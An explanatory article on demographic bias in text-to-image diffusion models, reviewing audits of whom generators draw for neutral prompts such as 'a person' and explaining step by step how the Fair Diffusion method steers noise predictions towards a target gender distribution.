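# Post-hoc fairness interventions for diffusion models such as Fair Diffusion, and what they leave unexamined about the model's generic human

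## How a diffusion model turns "a person" into a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model produces a picture from a written description, the prompt, by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Stable Diffusion, an openly released model, will draw someone for "a person" or "a firefighter" even though neither prompt mentions gender, skin tone or age. The people it draws vary much less than real people do. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers' documentation, warns that white and western cultures are often the default.

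Post-hoc fairness interventions change this mix when someone uses the trained model, without changing its training data or its weights (the numbers set during training). *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, Fair Diffusion. In this literature, protected attributes are characteristics such as apparent gender, skin tone and age. A neutral prompt names none of them, and an output proportion is the share of its pictures that show a given group.

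The phrase "the model's generic human" can refer either to the people in pictures generated from a neutral prompt or to the numbers inside the model that encode "a person" before there is any picture. Fairness methods mostly target the pictures. The steps that turn the numbers into pictures determine how much the pictures reveal about the numbers.

### From words to vectors

The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-part design that current systems share. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers called vectors, which together make up the prompt embedding. A much larger network, the denoiser, predicts noise. An autoencoder converts between pixels and a compressed version of the picture.

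The first versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million internet images and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. Each training batch held 32,768 image-text pairs. Training moved the vectors of each true pair closer together and those of the more than one billion false pairings further apart. This produced a shared space in which a caption lies near the pictures it fits.

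Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder and keeps its weights frozen. For "a person", the encoder outputs one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and the denoiser receives all of them. So even before anyone trains the image generator, the vectors for "person" reflect which words appear with which pictures on the internet.

Newer systems often replace CLIP with a language model. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen-Image, SANA, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2 among them. *i1* (2026) explains that Qwen-Image wraps the user's prompt in a system prompt, a standing instruction to describe colours, shapes, sizes and the background.

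Many commercial services have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) gives an example in which "a cherry tree in winter" is expanded to include bare branches, a light cover of snow and an overcast sky. A rewriter that expands "a person" in the same way has to describe a particular person, so it may specify age or gender before image generation starts.

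### From noise to a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder first shrinks each training picture by a factor of eight per side. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each, or 48 times fewer numbers in all. The denoiser works only on this compressed grid.

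Training then spoils the grid on purpose. In the notation of Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, the spoiled version at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean grid, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly one to nearly zero as t grows. The denoiser receives x_t, the step number and the prompt embedding, and has to predict ε. The training loss is the squared difference between the noise that went in and the noise that the denoiser predicted. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers: each location in the grid computes a weight for every token vector and takes in the weighted mixture, so the vector for "person" can count for more in one part of the picture than in another.

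Generation runs the process backwards. The program fills a grid with random numbers and gives it to the denoiser along with the embedding of "a person". The denoiser predicts the noise, and the program subtracts a small part of that prediction and returns the slightly cleaner grid to the denoiser. CompVis used 50 steps in its tests. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the grid into pixels.

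Later models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use a variant called flow matching. It mixes picture and noise along a straight line, and the network predicts the direction from the picture to the noise, ε − x_0, instead of the noise itself. Smith and colleagues hold that bias enters both kinds of model at the same points.

### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser that follows these steps and nothing more tends to produce pictures that match their prompts loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed the remedy that became standard. At every step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt (conditional) and one with an empty prompt (unconditional). The program then exaggerates the difference:

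guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

The number s is the guidance scale, which multiplies the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. If the unconditional prediction for one of the 16,384 values in the grid is 0.20 and the conditional one is 0.30, then at a scale of 7.5, the scale used in CompVis' example code, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. At a scale of 1, it would be 0.30, the same as the conditional prediction. If both predictions for another value are −0.40, the guided prediction is also −0.40 at any scale.

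Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional. This is equivalent, with s = 1 + w, and gives the same answer here: 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.20 = 0.95. One network can make both predictions because its developers blank out the prompt for some training examples, 10% in the later versions of Stable Diffusion 1.

Stronger guidance reduces variety. Ho and Salimans raised w from 0 to 4 on small pictures from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures with confidence, rose from about 54 to 260. The FID, a distance between the generated pictures and the real ones, first improved slightly, from 1.8 to 1.55, and then worsened to 26. Individual pictures became more typical of their class, but the set as a whole matched the spread of the real data less well. Ho and Salimans did not measure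 anything about people, though they warned that lost variety could do harm where the data underrepresent something. If the word "person" pulls predictions towards one kind of face, guidance plausibly multiplies that pull too. Fair Diffusion uses the same arithmetic and adds a term, fair guidance, which steers towards one group and away from another.

### Why one prompt gives many people

In Stable Diffusion, the text embedding of "a person" is identical every time, but the random noise changes between pictures. Park and colleagues write the picture as a function of these two inputs. Fixing both, along with the settings, produces the same face again.

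An output proportion is therefore an average over noise. Plitsis and colleagues define the probability that a prompt yields, say, a male-looking person as the expected value of that outcome over all the random draws, and estimate it from a finite number of draws. A result of "70% male" means that 70% of the random draws, passed through this embedding and this denoiser at this guidance scale, produced a picture that a person or classifier labelled male, and the model has no setting that stores this figure.

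The proportion also depends on the exact wording of the prompt. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion pictures from four prompts that all began "A photo with the face of". When the prompt ended with "a person", 54.8% of the faces were labelled female. The figure was 26.2% for "a human being", 22.6% for "one person", and 18.6% for "an individual". These phrases mean practically the same thing, yet anyone who tried only the first would have judged the model close to balanced. This is one reason to be cautious about inferring a model's general idea of a human being from the proportions for a single prompt.

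### Counting the people in the pictures

Hand-labelling is slow, so most researchers use a face classifier, a separate network that sorts faces into groups. Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 pictures for each of more than 150 occupations and counted the labels assigned by FairFace, a common classifier. Even with a perfectly balanced model, the share measured from 250 pictures would vary by chance, with a 95% margin of about six percentage points either way. Friedrich and colleagues count a share as fair if it is within four points of one half, so a perfectly balanced model would fall outside that range for roughly one occupation in five.

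Classifiers also make errors. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a test of two classifiers on faces generated from prompts that named the group, such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace matched the prompt on race for 95.7% of faces and on gender for 99.7%, while DeepFace matched it on race for 88% and on gender for 93%. Because such prompts produce clear cases, these figures may overstate the classifiers' accuracy on faces generated from neutral prompts. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that on photographs of real people, FairFace was right about gender 97% of the time, race 90% and age 73%.

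High accuracy still leaves a bias in the count, because the two kinds of mistake rarely cancel. If p is the true female share, and the classifier is right on a fraction α_F of women and α_M of men, it will report

p × α_F + (1 − p) × (1 − α_M)

Teo and colleagues tested this on StyleGAN2, an older face generator whose output was 64.2% female by hand count. Their classifier was right on 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, and it labeled 61.0% of the images female. Solving the equation for p gives (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638, which is 0.4 percentage points below the hand count. By the same equation, this classifier would label 48.2% of a balanced set female.

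Whether measurement error matters depends on the claim. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the paper's occupation pictures male, and argues that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could explain a result so far from 50%. That seems right. Error matters more when comparing two methods that both land near 50%. Teo and colleagues point to published improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than the measurement error they found.

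Greater accuracy would not fix the classifier's categories. FairFace has only two gender labels. Friedrich and colleagues say that gender is not binary and that they had no large-scale tool that could register more than two genders. A classifier labels apparent gender, and a generated face has no person behind it whose identity could confirm or correct the label. The race labels are just as open to dispute. FairFace has separate classes for Indian, Middle Eastern and Latino faces, which assumes that a face shows which one applies. Other audits use six skin tones instead, so their shares can't be converted into FairFace's.

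### Parity, and where to intervene

A count becomes a verdict on fairness only with a standard to hold it against. The one Friedrich and colleagues adopt is statistical parity:

P(x, y = 1 | a = 1) = P(x, y = 1 | a = 0)

Here x is a picture, y = 1 means the picture has a given label, such as "firefighter", and a is the protected attribute. The label must be equally probable for both groups. In practice, each group must appear equally often, so two groups each get half of the pictures. Going from the equation to this even split assumes that the two groups are equally common to begin with.

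Equal shares are one possible target distribution, meaning the proportions that an intervention should produce. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) defines the task for any target, then chooses equal shares. It also requires that "a photo of a male doctor" still yield a man, which a plain count would not check. Under another standard, which Smith and colleagues call proportional representation, the pictures should match outside statistics such as those on a country's workforce. The same pictures can meet one of these standards and fail the other, so choosing between them is a moral or political decision.

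Developers can pursue a target by changing the data, the training or the deployment. Changing the data means filtering or rebalancing the pictures before training. Friedrich and colleagues report that the developers of GLIDE, an earlier diffusion model, tried filtering, but the model remained biased and generalised less well. Changing the training means adding a fairness term to the loss, or adjusting a finished model's weights with further training. Changing the deployment means leaving the weights alone and altering the prompt, its embedding, the activations inside the denoiser or the guidance sum while the model runs. Post-hoc interventions belong to this third group, although the literature does not always classify them that way. Gaintseva and colleagues, for example, list Fair Diffusion among methods that need retraining, although it does not need any.

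If a deployment-stage method makes the pictures for "a person" match the target distribution, what has anyone learned about the model that generated them?

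## What image generators draw when asked for a person

Judging a corrected set of pictures requires a description of the uncorrected ones. At the level of outputs, the generic human is whoever appears when a prompt asks for a person and specifies nothing else. Researchers often call this figure the model's default person, but they measure it in three ways that can disagree:

- The most frequent person belongs to the group that fills the largest share of the pictures. Counting finds it.
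- The most central person resembles all the other pictures most closely on average. Similarity scores find it.
- The unmarked person is the one whom a speaker, or a model that matches pictures to captions, describes as just "a person", with no adjective. Labelling tests find it.

Suppose a generator draws 100 people, of whom 40 look 25 years old, 30 look 45 and 30 look 65. The most frequent age is 25, but the most central is 45, because a 45-year-old differs from the whole set by 14 years on average, compared with 18 for a 25-year-old and 22 for a 65-year-old. The unmarked age depends on which ages people mention when they describe a picture, so it can't be found by counting the pictures.

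### The person who needs no adjective

The idea of markedness comes from linguistics, where Nikolai Trubetzkoy used it for pairs of speech sounds in which one has a feature the other lacks. Roman Jakobson extended it to meaning. "Lion" is unmarked and "lioness" is marked, because the word for the female needs an extra ending. Later writers applied the idea to social groups, calling a group unmarked when speakers take it for granted. For example, people say "a male nurse" but rarely "a female nurse".

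Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP treats some people as unmarked. They used 86,744 photographs of real faces from FairFace, a dataset in which human annotators labeled each face with one of seven races, two genders and nine age ranges. They used cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in closer directions, to compare CLIP's vector for each photograph with its vectors for "a photo of a person" and for more specific captions such as "a photo of a Black person" or "a photo of a female person". A face counted as unmarked for race if "a photo of a person" scored higher than all seven racial captions. They repeated the comparison with the gender captions and with the age captions. Because FairFace's groups differ in size, they discarded photographs at random until the groups were equal, and averaged the results over 10,000 such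 draws.

| Competing captions | Faces in the photographs | Share for which "a person" scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Race | White | 47.9% |
| Race | Middle Eastern | under 17% |
| Race | Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian | 5.0% or less each |
| Gender | Male | 26.7% |
| Gender | Female | 15.2% |
| Age | 30 to 39 | 57.9% |
| Age | Over 70 | 6.7% |
| Age | Under 10 | under 1% |

White faces made up one seventh of the balanced set but, by these figures, roughly 60% or more of the faces that CLIP matched to the plain caption. Combining attributes widened the racial gap. In every age range, CLIP matched white men to the plain caption rather than a racial one at least 40% of the time, but did so for Black women less than 15% of the time. Age also affected how often CLIP marked gender. It matched 91.5% of women in their thirties to a gender caption, but only 60.8% of women over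 70.

The results support the claim that CLIP marks race less often for white faces and gender less often for men, but they do not show that "a person" is usually the best-fitting caption for a white man. Even for white faces, a racial caption scored highest slightly more than half of the time, and for men, a gender caption scored highest nearly three quarters of the time. Rates for different attributes are hard to compare because the plain caption competed with seven racial captions but only two gender captions.

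Two related tests found a similar racial pattern in CLIP, for which adding "white" to "person" apparently changes very little. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared "a photo of a person" with "a photo of a white person" on three sets of white faces. The plain caption was the closer match for 51%, 54% and 33% of them, so the specific caption did better on the third set. For Black and Asian faces, the caption that named the race was the closer match. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) blended photographs of Black men into photographs of white men in steps of 5%. The similarity to the Black caption changed with the blend, while the similarities to "person" and to the white caption stayed nearly equal and nearly flat.

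This probably comes from how people write captions. Someone who posts a photograph of a white man on an English-language website seldom mentions that he is white, so both the word "person" and the absence of a racial term are associated with white faces in the training data. Wolfe and Caliskan similarly argue that CLIP arranges faces by the categories people used to describe similar pictures.

Wolfe and Caliskan's test of CLIP is a limited guide to what image generators produce. It matches words to a given face, whereas a generator has to produce a face from words. The test also depends on CLIP's image network, which Stable Diffusion does not use to generate images, and it used a smaller version of CLIP than the one in the first versions of Stable Diffusion. The result makes a skew towards white men more likely in generated images, but confirming it requires examining the images themselves.

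### Why similarity is not frequency

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, examined pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the latest open version. They generated 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts. The base prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person". The other prompts replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "person of nonbinary gender", added one of six continents or 27 countries, or did both.

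Ghosh and Caliskan compared prompts by turning the pictures into CLIP vectors and averaging the cosine similarity over all 2,500 pairs with one picture from each prompt. Pictures of a "person" had an average similarity of 0.64 to those of a "man", 0.59 to those of a "woman" and 0.41 to those of a "person of nonbinary gender". They concluded that the model's default gender for a person is male. The order was the same for most countries, but for Bangladesh, Mexico and Egypt, the pictures of "a person" were closer to those of women than to those of men.

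It is tempting to read 0.64 against 0.59 as a small majority of men, but a mean similarity cannot be converted into a share. Suppose that a fraction p of the "person" pictures show women, that these women look like the ones drawn for "woman", and that the men look like the ones drawn for "man". Write MM for the average similarity between two pictures of men, WW for two pictures of women, and MW for a man and a woman. Then

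similarity to "man" = (1 − p) × MM + p × MW

similarity to "woman" = p × WW + (1 − p) × MW

Both scores depend on p, on how much the men resemble one another, and on how much the women resemble one another. The values below are invented, but every row reproduces the published scores exactly.

| MM | WW | MW | Share of women (p) | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
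| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.64 | 0.59 |

A set of pictures can be closer to "man" whether 30%, 50% or 60% of them show women. In the 60% case, this happens because the men look so alike.

Wolfe and Caliskan's photographs give some evidence about which row is more realistic. Images of women were slightly more alike in CLIP's space (0.592) than images of men (0.566). If generated pictures follow that pattern, a score closer to "man" implies a male majority. But Ghosh and Caliskan did not sort their pictures by gender, to avoid misgendering faces based on looks, so their gender result can't be checked against a count.

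Other studies, however, found that Stable Diffusion drew more women than men. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, generated 50 pictures for the single word "person". Stable Diffusion drew women in 66% of them and men in 28%, while DALL-E 2, an earlier OpenAI model, drew 70% men. With 50 pictures, chance alone can move a share by about 13 points either way, so both majorities are probably real but their size is uncertain. Teo and colleagues also counted more women than men for "a person". These counts don't refute Ghosh and Caliskan, because the prompts differ and the versions of Stable Diffusion may too, but they make it unsafe to repeat, as later papers have, that Stable Diffusion draws a man when asked for a person.

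The geographical result is stronger, with gaps many times larger than the one between men and women. "Person" scored 0.71 with "person from Europe" and 0.68 with "person from North America", but only about 0.4 with Africa and Asia. Among countries, the scores ranged from 0.77 for the United States to 0.31 for Papua New Guinea. When Ghosh and Caliskan looked at the pictures, the ones for "person" showed light-skinned faces. Uniformity cannot explain the gaps either. Pictures of people from Papua New Guinea and Ethiopia had the lowest scores even though they varied much less among themselves than pictures of Americans, which should have raised their scores by the arithmetic above.

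All these scores come from CLIP, which has biases of its own. Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge this problem and answer that Stable Diffusion also relies on CLIP. That makes CLIP a relevant measure but hardly an independent one, which is why their visual check matters.

A central face can hide proportions even when no CLIP score is involved. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, made composite portraits from Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model. They generated many pictures for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" or "a felon", aligned the faces by the eyes, and took the median value of every pixel, so each composite shows a person the model never drew. If 60 pictures out of 100 are dark at some point and 40 are light, the median there is dark, and the light pictures barely affect it. A face classifier labelled only six of the 40 composites (15%) as women, but the share of women in the underlying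 pictures could be much higher. The composites are still useful for showing a bias at a glance, which was their purpose.

### Two commercial generators, four phrases

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) has the most detailed count for neutral prompts. Balestri also criticises methods such as Fair Diffusion for not examining how a model represents a generic human. The study tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (also called Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available on 28 January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model drew each prompt 400 times at default settings, producing 3,200 pictures. Balestri kept all of them and used the DeepFace classifier to label the gender, race and age of the main face in each.

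Gemini drew women in 93.7% of its pictures and GPT drew men in 70.6%. The pooled figure of 61.5% female describes neither model. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as white. It labelled no one in Gemini's 1,600 attempts as Black or Asian, and labelled 38 of GPT's people as Black and six as Asian. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, and children and old people rarely appeared.

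The results for the separate prompts are more surprising. The table also gives the average skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

| Prompt | Men, GPT | Men, Gemini | Monk tone, GPT | Monk tone, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 3.52 | 5.14 |
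| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 3.42 | 4.49 |

GPT drew almost no women for "a human being" but nearly three quarters women for "someone". Neither chance nor classifier error can explain this shift of 72 points. With 400 pictures per prompt, chance accounts for less than five points either way, and DeepFace's error rate for gender is far smaller than the shift. The table shows that both models drew mostly women for "someone", although Balestri writes at one point that the models' opposite leanings persist across all four phrasings.

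### Does GPT have a default person?

GPT Image 1.5 produces different gender mixes for phrases that mean the same thing. If the model had one default person that it drew whenever nothing else was specified, the mixes should be roughly the same. Balestri attributes the difference to female associations that the word "someone" has in the model. That is plausible, but it makes the default a property of the phrase rather than of the model. "A human being" and "someone" have different defaults, and nothing in the data shows that either is the model's real one.

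The overall figure of 70.6% men is the average of the four prompts, weighted equally. One could instead define a single default by weighting each phrase by how often people use it. If "someone" made up half of all requests and the other three phrases shared the rest equally, the figure would fall to about 56%. That average would help estimate what the public sees, but it would depend on users' habits as much as on the model, so it could change even if the model stayed the same.

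Other attributes varied less with the wording. Balestri reports a white majority for every phrase, and GPT's average ages stayed between 29 and 34. It is therefore reasonable to say that GPT Image 1.5 has a default race and age range, at least across these four phrases, but not a default gender. Gemini drew mostly women whatever the phrase, but the skin tone of its people depended on the wording. On the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification with six skin types from pale to very dark, 71% of Gemini's pictures for "a person" fell in type III or darker, compared with 31% for "a human being". Which attributes change with the wording thus depends on the model, and these data do not fit the idea of a "default person" whose gender, age and complexion come as a set.

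Balestri goes further and reads the results as evidence of the centre of each model's internal space for representing humans. The audit treated both models as black boxes, so it could not observe that space. It also cannot separate the image model from the rest of the service, where a prompt rewriter could turn "someone" and "a human being" into different descriptions. Balestri also suggests that Gemini may draw many women because Google overcorrected for the male bias of its training data. No test in the paper supports or rules this out. If this is right, Gemini's pictures already reflect a fairness intervention, and an outsider who measures them is not observing the model's untouched default.

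### Skin tone, makeup and the classifier's labels

Skin tone is hard to measure in a generated picture because warm light makes skin look darker. Balestri evened out the contrast, then corrected the colour using the brightest parts of the background. A program then located the face, excluded the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and sorted the remaining pixels into four colour groups. It averaged the largest groups and matched the result to the nearest reference colour on each skin-tone scale.

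This procedure can't remove makeup. Balestri noticed that many of the generated women wore blush or warm-toned contouring on their cheeks, which lie inside the measured area. Makeup can therefore make a woman's measured skin tone darker than the complexion the picture is meant to convey. Balestri did not measure the size of this effect.

Balestri also found that women in the pictures had darker skin than men, and attributes this partly to makeup. But Gemini drew darker skin than GPT and far more women, so women would look darker in the pooled pictures even if neither model treated the sexes differently. Across GPT's prompts, the pattern was reversed. "Someone", which produced the most women, had the lightest average skin tone, and "an individual", which produced 92% men, had the darkest. Balestri's tables do not compare women with men within each model, which would settle the question.

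The share labelled white is also somewhat uncertain, because DeepFace classifies race less accurately than gender and its label hides variation. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people white, yet their average Monk skin tone for "a person" was just above 5, in the middle of the scale. Tanned or heavily made-up white faces could explain both results, as could faces of ambiguous ancestry that DeepFace classified as white. Still, the near absence of the darkest skin types is consistent with the racial labels. DeepFace, like FairFace, has only two gender labels.

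All four prompts were in English and asked for a photorealistic picture, so the figures may not hold for other languages or for drawings. The figures also come from the models as they stood on a single date.

### Audits of later models

OpenAI has since released successors to GPT Image 1.5, which it describes in *ChatGPT Images 2.0* and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Several audits from the second half of 2026 cover newer models, but they examine occupations, scenes or other traits and do not repeat Balestri's count for "a person". His figures therefore can't be assumed to hold for the current systems.

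The occupational audits still find that generators draw many men and that the prompt's wording strongly affects how many. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) prompted Midjourney, a popular commercial generator, with 67 occupations, once by job title and once by a description of the role, without naming a gender. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures for job titles and 65.7% of those for descriptions. These are rough estimates, since each occupation had only one picture per type of prompt.

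*Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that successive versions of Stable Diffusion have become more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of the male share across five phrasings of the same occupation prompt rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But each share came from only 20 pictures, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points if the true share were 80% and about 11 if it were 50%. Much of the reported sensitivity could be noise, and the noise grows as a model gets closer to an even gender split, as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did. Balestri's 400 pictures per phrase are much better evidence that wording matters.

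The number of people in the picture also matters. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) compared prompts for one software engineer with prompts for a team, using GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. Both models favoured men when drawing single engineers. For teams, GPT Image 2 showed no significant preference and Imagen 4 showed a much weaker one, and most teams had a mixture of skin tones. The same models can evidently draw varied people, so a default measured on single portraits is a poor guide to how they draw groups. When asked for one person, they repeatedly draw the same kind of person, whereas "a team" may itself suggest variety, perhaps because photographs of teams in the training data often show mixed groups.

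Image generators fill in a person's attractiveness as well as their gender, race and age. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, audited 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8, with prompts that never mentioned looks. They had 550 American adults rate generated faces and photographs of real people for attractiveness from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher, with GPT Image 2 at 4.91. The typical generated person is therefore unusually good-looking by these raters' standards. A set of pictures with equal numbers of men and women could satisfy statistical parity and still have this skew, because parity constrains only the attributes that someone has chosen to count.

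The proportions measured on neutral prompts also don't show how hard a default is to override. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,831 sets of three prompts, each set describing the same scene in three ways: neutrally, with a stereotyped attribute and with the opposite attribute. Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of the neutral pictures and the opposite in 5%. Those figures overstate its general tendency, because Dai and colleagues had kept only scenes in which the model leaned towards the stereotype, about a third of the candidates by one judge's scores. In scenes where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotyped attribute but only 54% of requests for its opposite, and it drew the stereotype anyway in 31% of the latter. For example, it drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation" and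 also in every picture sampled for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

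## How Fair Diffusion changes the proportions

Adding "woman" to a prompt does not reliably override a default, as Qwen-Image's images of movers show. Fair Diffusion steers the model's noise predictions and leaves the user's prompt unchanged. Friedrich and colleagues first tested it on the gender of people drawn in various occupations. The journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024), added a test on age and trials on three more models.

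### Choosing a direction

Before generation starts, Fair Diffusion checks the prompt against a lookup table. Each entry pairs a concept that someone considers biased, such as "firefighter", with descriptions used to steer the image, such as "female person" and "male person". Anyone who deploys the model can fill in the table, and a company could build it into a service where users never see it. The table helps only with prompts that its author anticipated. Friedrich and colleagues leave automatic detection of biased concepts to future work. They steered every picture in their experiments, so they did not test how well a table catches the prompts that need correcting.

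When a prompt matches an entry, the program draws a group at random from the target distribution. With a 50/50 target, "female" and "male" are equally likely. If it draws "female", it steers that picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", and if it draws "male", it does the reverse. The draw does not depend on whom the model would have depicted without steering. A user who wants a 70/30 split changes only the probability of the draw.

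The proportions therefore come from the draw, provided that the steering works. Let q be the probability of drawing "female", F the fraction of pictures steered towards women that show women, and M the fraction steered towards men that show men. Then

share of women = q × F + (1 − q) × (1 − M)

If steering always succeeds, the share of women equals q, the probability of steering towards women. If q is 0.5 and steering towards women works 90% of the time while steering towards men always works, the share is 45%. But if steering works only 60% of the time in each direction, the share is still exactly 50%, because the two kinds of failure cancel. An even split is therefore good evidence of effective steering only for occupations whose images were lopsided without it.

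### The fair guidance term

At each step, the program computes

ε̄(z_t, c_p, c_e) = ε(z_t) + s_g × [ε(z_t, c_p) − ε(z_t)] + γ(z_t, c_e)

Here z_t is the noisy grid at the current step, c_p is the prompt embedding, and c_e stands for the embeddings of the steering descriptions. ε(z_t) is the noise prediction without a prompt, and ε(z_t, c_p) is the prediction with the prompt. The last term, γ, is the fair guidance, and everything before it is ordinary classifier-free guidance at scale s_g.

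Friedrich and colleagues take γ from Semantic Guidance, an image-editing method that largely the same group published as *SEGA* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023). For each steering description, the denoiser makes one more prediction, and the program subtracts the unconditional prediction from it:

ψ_i = ± [ε(z_t, c_i) − ε(z_t)]

The sign is plus for a description to steer towards and minus for one to steer away from. The program keeps the values of ψ_i that are largest in magnitude, multiplies them by an edit scale s_e, and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the results for all the descriptions to get γ, apart from two adjustments to its timing.

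Bayes' rule gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. The probability that a description c fits a noisy grid z is proportional to p(z | c) / p(z). If the denoiser's predictions were exact, the difference ε(z, c) − ε(z) would equal −ω × ∇ log p(c | z), where ω is the noise level and ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. Removing that difference as noise would move the grid towards pictures that fit the description better. Brack and colleagues point out that a real network's predictions are not exact gradients, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the method works, and the case for it has to be empirical.

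Steering with a pair of opposites has a further advantage. If the program kept all the values, the unconditional predictions would cancel:

γ = s_e × [ε(z_t, "female person") − ε(z_t, "male person")]

Anything the two descriptions share, such as a face and shoulders, would cancel out, leaving the difference the model has learned between a female person and a male one. That difference may include hair, makeup and clothing as well as the face. Brack and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Diffusion has severe biases in the features it associates with gender, and that edits made with their method inevitably inherit these biases.

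### Where and when the steering acts

The code that Friedrich, Brack and colleagues released for *Fair Diffusion* (2023) sets the threshold at 0.95, which discards 95% of the values for each description and leaves about 820 of the grid's 16,384. Brack and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of the values is enough for most edits, although changing the style of a whole picture takes 10% or more. The remaining values tend to lie where the edit belongs. When Brack and colleagues added "glasses" to a picture of a young man, the values above the threshold clustered around his eyes. This is why a steered firefighter can keep the same helmet and background.

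The program also starts steering only after a warm-up period. The early steps settle most of a picture's composition and the later ones refine it, so the delay protects the layout. Brack and colleagues report that a warm-up of 15 steps or more mostly limits an edit to details, while strong changes in composition need a shorter one. The Fair Diffusion code uses 10 steps. *Strike a POSE* (2026), an audit of how image generators depict gender, used the same settings, with 10 warm-up steps out of 50, when it ran Fair Diffusion for comparison.

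The second adjustment, momentum, strengthens a push that keeps going in the same direction. The program keeps a running average ν of past guidance, which starts at zero:

γ_t = (sum of the scaled ψ_i) + 0.3 × ν_t

ν_(t+1) = 0.6 × ν_t + 0.4 × γ_t

The average builds up during the warm-up, before the program applies γ, so the first push is stronger than it would be otherwise.

### One firefighter

The example in the code uses the prompt "a photo of the face of a firefighter", a guidance scale of 7 and an edit scale of 4 for each description. Suppose the draw comes out "female". At every step the denoiser makes four predictions: one without text, one for the prompt and one for each of the two steering descriptions. The table gives invented predictions for a single value in the grid.

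| Text given to the denoiser | Prediction | Difference from no text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | |
| "a photo of the face of a firefighter" | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| "female person" | 0.26 | +0.06 |
| "male person" | 0.15 | −0.05 |

During the first 10 steps, the program uses only classifier-free guidance, so the prediction for this value is 0.20 + 7 × 0.10 = 0.90. After that, it adds fair guidance. Steering towards "female person" adds 4 × 0.06 = 0.24. Steering away from "male person" reverses the sign of −0.05 and adds 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. If both differences are large enough to pass the threshold, the prediction becomes 1.34. If the difference for "male person" is too small, its contribution is zero and the prediction is 1.14. If the draw had been "male", both contributions would have changed sign, giving 0.46.

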